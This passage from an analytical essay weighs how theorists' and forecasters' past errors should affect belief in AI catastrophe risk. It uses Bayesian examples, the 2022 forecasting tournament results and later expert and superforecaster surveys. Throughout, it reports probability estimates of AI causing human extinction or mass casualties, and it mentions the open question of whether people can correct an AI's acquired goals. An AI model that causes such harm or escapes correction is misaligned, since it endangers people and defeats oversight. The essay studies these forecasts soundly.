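In this model, a theorist's errors can only remove the confidence that deference added, so however many he makes, the probability of the thesis does not fall below 0.30. An uninformative theorist would be just as likely to affirm the thesis if it were false as if it were true, so the hearer should ignore his affirmation and rely on the other grounds. To lower the probability further, the errors would have to show that he is wrong more often than chance, which would make his affirmation evidence against the thesis.

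Since Yudkowsky's route errors amount to roughly one independent failure, the row for one error suits them best.

### Hard questions, youth and selection

The model treats every question as a choice between two answers. Forecasting how and when people will build AGI is much harder, and even a very good theorist will usually be wrong. Suppose a reliable theorist gets such questions right 30% of the time and an uninformative one 10% of the time. A single error then lowers the probability that the theorist is reliable only to 0.44, and the probability that the thesis is true only to 0.42. These figures illustrate Ngo's remark about the price of entry, which seems fair for errors about the route to AGI.

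The theorist's youth at the time of the error can be included in a similar way. If the error is twenty years old, the hearer might think there is an even chance that the theorist's thinking has since changed so much that the error is no evidence of their current reliability. The chance that the theorist is reliable is then halfway between 0.29 and 0.50, and the probability of the thesis is 0.41. Admitting the error helps to the extent that it makes such a change more likely. Merely withdrawing a prediction after it has failed does very little, because reliable and unreliable theorists both do that.

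Selection can make a much bigger difference. Suppose a critic searches all of a theorist's predictions and lists five errors. If there were 40 predictions, a reliable theorist would have made about eight errors, and the critic could almost certainly have found five. The list is then nearly worthless as evidence, and the probability of the thesis stays at 0.44. If there were only ten predictions, a reliable theorist would have had about a 3% chance of making five or more errors and an uninformative one a 62% chance, so the probability falls to 0.31. The weight of the list therefore depends on how many predictions the critic left out. Garfinkel's examples matter a good deal if they are the main beliefs that guided Yudkowsky's career, because nobody has many of those, but Garfinkel decided that he couldn't defend that description.

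Selection affects reviews of predictions as well as critics' lists. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review, found that most of the predictions it checked about 2025 had overestimated AI progress. It warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. An average over published predictions may therefore make the field look more prone to overestimating progress than it is.

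Garfinkel also worries about a particular kind of unreliability, in which a theorist with a taste for drama announces disaster nearly every time rather than at random. Suppose the alternative to a reliable theorist is an alarmist who would announce disaster with probability 0.95 whether or not it was coming. The theorist's warning then raises the probability of the thesis from 0.30 to only 0.39. If the hearer learns of one earlier false alarm, the probability drops to 0.33, because we would expect false alarms from an alarmist. In this version, the nanotechnology prediction is stronger evidence about the theorist's reliability than a mistake about hardware, even though it is older and has nothing to do with AI.

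However, Yudkowsky also seems to have erred by expecting AI to progress too slowly, which suggests that he doesn't always exaggerate. Bensinger recalls that Yudkowsky expected AI to master the board game Go later than the researcher Carl Shulman expected, and that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky probably expected AGI later than other people who worried about it.

### When the other grounds are not independent

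The model assumes that the hearer's 0.30 does not depend on the theorist. This is false for many people, because most of what they know about AI risk comes from Yudkowsky, Bostrom, or friends who have read them.

Suppose the hearer's 0.30 belief in the thesis already takes the theorist's word into account. Without that word, it would have been about 0.19. Hearing the theorist again should not raise it to 0.44, because that would count the same word twice. Learning that the theorist was wrong about the route to AGI should lower it from 0.30 to 0.25, and enough errors would lower it to 0.19. Errors can therefore remove some of the support that the hearer mistook for independent grounds.

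People in a close community can easily count one person's testimony several times. If a hearer starts with an independent probability of 0.30 for the thesis, listens to the theorist, and then treats two friends who are only repeating him as separate witnesses, the probability rises to 0.73. *Dangers of deference* warns that this kind of error reinforces itself when people choose whom to trust by looking at whom others already trust. In *Ingroup Deference*, Philip Trammell makes a similar point about effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible. Its members hold unusual beliefs about the chance that AI will kill everyone, and he thinks that, to a first approximation, they shouldn't defer to one another.

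Commenters on Garfinkel's post ran into the same problem when one of them brought up Nate Soares. Soares came to the field much later than Yudkowsky, has years of research experience, and gives about the same probability of doom for about the same reasons, so his view seemed to be independent support for Yudkowsky's. Another commenter replied that MIRI was unlikely to have made Soares its director if he had disagreed. Soares may well have checked the argument himself and found it sound. But people who can't check it themselves cannot tell how much of his agreement is independent, so they should give it rather less weight than they would give a fully independent opinion.

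## Whether accurate forecasters hold different views on long-term risk

We could find people who have proved accurate on many questions and ask how worried they are about AI, instead of reconstructing one theorist's record from old blog posts. If the most accurate were mostly unworried, that would count against the core risk thesis. The largest attempt to check this, a 2022 tournament, has so far found no connection between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. Forecasters with excellent records also badly underestimated AI progress, so the people who fear AI are not the only ones who misjudged how it would develop.

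### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains

(0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry

Lower scores are better, and the overall score is the average over many questions. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 90% instead, they can expect 0.25, the same as if they said 50% every time.

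Good calibration is not enough for a good score. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so scores only help us compare people who answered the same questions.

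A forecast can be scored only if it has a probability, a date and an agreed test. Most statements by the early writers on AI risk lack at least one of these. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that he tended to picture the basement scenario, but he didn't say how probable it was or when it would happen. Bostrom had no strong opinion about how long superintelligence would take. MIRI's estimate of extinction gives a probability but no date, and it applies only if governments don't respond aggressively, so people could disagree about what counts as an aggressive response. Yudkowsky's forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad is a rare exception.

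Many estimates of extinction risk are below 1%, and probabilities that small are also hard to test. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen, both scores are so close to zero that a single ordinary question would outweigh the difference. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) reproduces a 2013 passage in which Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock wrote that nobody had worked out how to test probabilities below 1% in a tournament. They doubted that anyone would live long enough to finish such a tournament.

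### The tournament

Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. The other 89 were experts, many of whom specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. Participants answered 172 questions, some about the next couple of years and some about the rest of the century, and tried to change one another's minds.

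The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the first results, in which the median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. According to a commenter, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from a general tendency to expect disaster.

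Few participants changed their minds, even though the institute paid for persuasive arguments. Several blamed the format. One recalled forgetting their own reasoning while waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an atypical sample, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

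These numbers also may not measure stable beliefs. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute guessed that the wording affected the tournament's participants less because they were more used to probabilities or already had firm opinions. The commenter who raised the problem replied that an effect that large could be much smaller among participants and still matter.

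By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on these 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and domain experts were also about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

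### What the forecasters missed about AI

The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what AI actually achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

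Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the two Olympiad figures would earn Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Neither group expected the Olympiad result, but the experts were less wrong on all four questions.

The four results favour the experts' picture of AI over the superforecasters', but how strongly depends on whether we treat them as independent. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters', which gives about 65 to 1. But the same general progress in language models led to all four. If we count them as a single result and use the average probabilities, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1.

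The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median climate expert 0.60 million. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They may have expected too much of new technology in general and been lucky that AI advanced as quickly as they predicted. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of current trends.

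The tournament also asked how fast spending on AI training would grow, which is close to a route claim. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which expected growth of 34% to 91% a year. Superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and experts 6% to 20%. Some who expected little growth argued that costs had been stable for years and that big companies were cutting back. Even on the experts' highest figures, spending would have taken almost seven years to rise from $60 million to $200 million, and on the superforecasters' figures it would have taken about seventeen. Yet by early 2026 a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch. Even after seeing ten years of deep learning, the forecasters of 2022 made a smaller version of Yudkowsky's 2008 mistake about how much hardware AI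 would use.

### Why accuracy didn't separate the worried from the unworried

The simplest explanation for the missing correlation is that worried and unworried people made much the same short-term forecasts. According to the tournament's report, the participants most and least concerned about AI showed "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people both give an event a 60% chance, we can't use its outcome to judge which of them is right about the year 2100.

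Luck also hides differences in skill. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses simulations to show that even 100 questions are too few to reveal real differences in long-run accuracy. Suppose every event in a tournament is a coin flip. One forecaster says 50% each time, which is right, and another says 40% or 60% at random. The second forecaster gets the better score 31% of the time over 38 questions and 14% of the time over 100 questions.

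A correlation between accuracy and risk estimates could therefore look much weaker than it is. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. With 169 people, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero extends about 0.15 in each direction, so the tournament could easily have failed to detect a correlation that small. The dropouts make the interval wider.

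The participants were also too alike in skill. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the 3rd percentile, so the tournament could clearly detect large differences in skill. But comparing only good forecasters with very good ones can easily miss a link between accuracy and views on long-term risk.

Most of the 38 questions were not about AI. Those about AI mostly concerned test scores and similar indicators, and none of the results the institute highlights is about what goals a trained AI acquires or whether people can correct it. No long-run question has an answer yet, and a few years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about which forecasters are right. Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance between 2022 and 2100 and another gives it 1%, both spread evenly over the period. The first would put the chance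 of no catastrophe in the first three years at 99.1% and the second at 99.96%, so three years without one barely favours the second.

The null result counts against the popular argument that we should accept superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk because superforecasters are usually right. Within this group, the more accurate forecasters did not give lower estimates. But the result doesn't show that the low estimates are wrong, or that everyone's opinion about long-term risk is equally good.

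### Other evidence on whether skill carries over

The original tournament identified superforecasters by their rank at the end of seasons that lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). They stayed accurate in later seasons, so they were not just lucky. But their record comes from questions with answers due within months, on topics like elections and border disputes, so it is weak evidence of how well they can forecast a technology that doesn't exist yet.

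The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few good comparisons between the two groups, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. There is even less evidence about forecasts of distant events. The blogger niplav, who has studied how accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead, knows of no large collection of forecasts made more than ten years in advance whose outcomes are now known. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that people often assume someone who is well calibrated over months will also be well calibrated over decades.

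As a substitute for waiting to see which forecasts came true, participants in the 2022 tournament were asked to predict one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. That might be a sign of good judgement, but it might also be an artefact. Nearly half of the participants were superforecasters, who mostly gave low estimates, and people who assume others think as they do will predict better in a like-minded crowd. A commenter found a hint in the other direction: the first three forecasters that Scott Alexander singled out for repeated success in his yearly contests, including the team Samotsvety, all had higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample, and that he might have noticed it because he agreed with them.

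In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This design is better than relying on unrelated forecasts to separate the two sides, because each side says in advance what would count against its view.

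AI experts have not been consistent either. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AI researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. They also find that people with similar training in the same organization often reach very different conclusions about risk from the same data.

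### Holding sceptics to the same standard

If wrong expectations about AI are a reason to trust the risk theorists less, the same applies to sceptics. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, was less worried than Yudkowsky but also made errors, such as leaning slightly towards the view that copies of human brains would arrive before AI.

That error could matter to Hanson's view of the danger. A copied human brain would come with human values, so anyone who expected such copies first had less reason to worry about instilling goals in a machine. Whether or not Hanson reasoned this way, that reason for calm no longer applies. His other reason, that no single project would leave the rest of the world behind, has held up so far. His record is therefore mixed in much the same way as Yudkowsky's.

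More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of over 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a benchmark of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that 33% was only 5 of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had collectively solved three of them already.

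Experts were further off about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030. Many who gave low estimates argued that language models were incapable of such work and that it would take an entirely new architecture. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, as saying that we were "very far away" from AI contributing anything serious.

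On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved one of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents relied heavily on a strategy by two mathematicians, and a computer checked the proof. Unless OpenAI's unreleased model works very differently from its predecessors, the sceptics were wrong about how AI would get this far as well as when.

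They may still get a good score. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution to one of its prize problems, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, read the rules and gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030, about twice the median. Someone who correctly expected AI to solve a problem in 2026 but overlooked the rule would do much worse on the 2027 question. A good score therefore depends partly on careful reading, which has little to do with understanding AI.

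People who worry about AI have done fairly well on similar questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people. Three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results, such as extinction.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
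| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, though only a minority did. Averaged over the seven questions, about 77% of these ranges contained the answer, which is good calibration. Calibration was much worse for revenue, at 58%.

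This was an easier test than the 2022 tournament, since respondents forecast only a year ahead and had the latest scores. No group of sceptics answered the same questions, so the survey can't show that worried people forecast better. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

Some optimists have expected too much. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records. He gave no probability or test, so nobody can score the prediction, but few people would say it came true on time.

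No group has a clearly better forecasting record overall. People who expected rapid progress have predicted AI's capabilities more accurately, and in the 2022 tournament, the group that gave higher estimates of risk was also less surprised by AI progress. This is some reason to give more weight to the views of people worried about AI risk on the pace of progress, but not to their views on AI's goals.

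Counting only one side's errors can skew a hearer's estimate. Suppose the hearer from the previous section, who gives the core risk thesis a 30% probability on other grounds, listens to a theorist who affirms it and an equally credible sceptic who denies it. Their testimony cancels out, so the probability stays at 30%. It falls to 25% if the hearer then learns of one error by the theorist, and returns to 30% if the hearer also learns of a comparable error by the sceptic.

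### What faster progress would do to the forecasters' own estimates

Superforecasters have started to correct their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from spring 2026 with those from nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, superforecasters moved up by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20. The two groups now nearly agree, and superforecasters expect AGI slightly sooner, in 2047 rather than 2050. Progress may already be faster than these forecasts too. Both groups predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours, with 80% reliability. An Anthropic model reached just over three hours before the survey closed.

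Superforecasters do think some kinds of harm from AI are likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%.

Experts in the same survey also estimated how the speed of AI progress affects the risk of a much larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

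These answers let us estimate how much it matters that forecasters underestimated AI. Suppose someone accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress the other 80%, ignoring anything in between. Their overall estimate of catastrophe is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If the surprises of the past few years persuade them to raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, their estimate rises to 6.8%. That is a good reason to take the moderate thesis more seriously. But even if they become certain of rapid progress, their estimate will be only 10%. To approach MIRI's 90%, they would have to change their minds about what happens once very capable AI exists, and none of the forecasts scored so far tests that.
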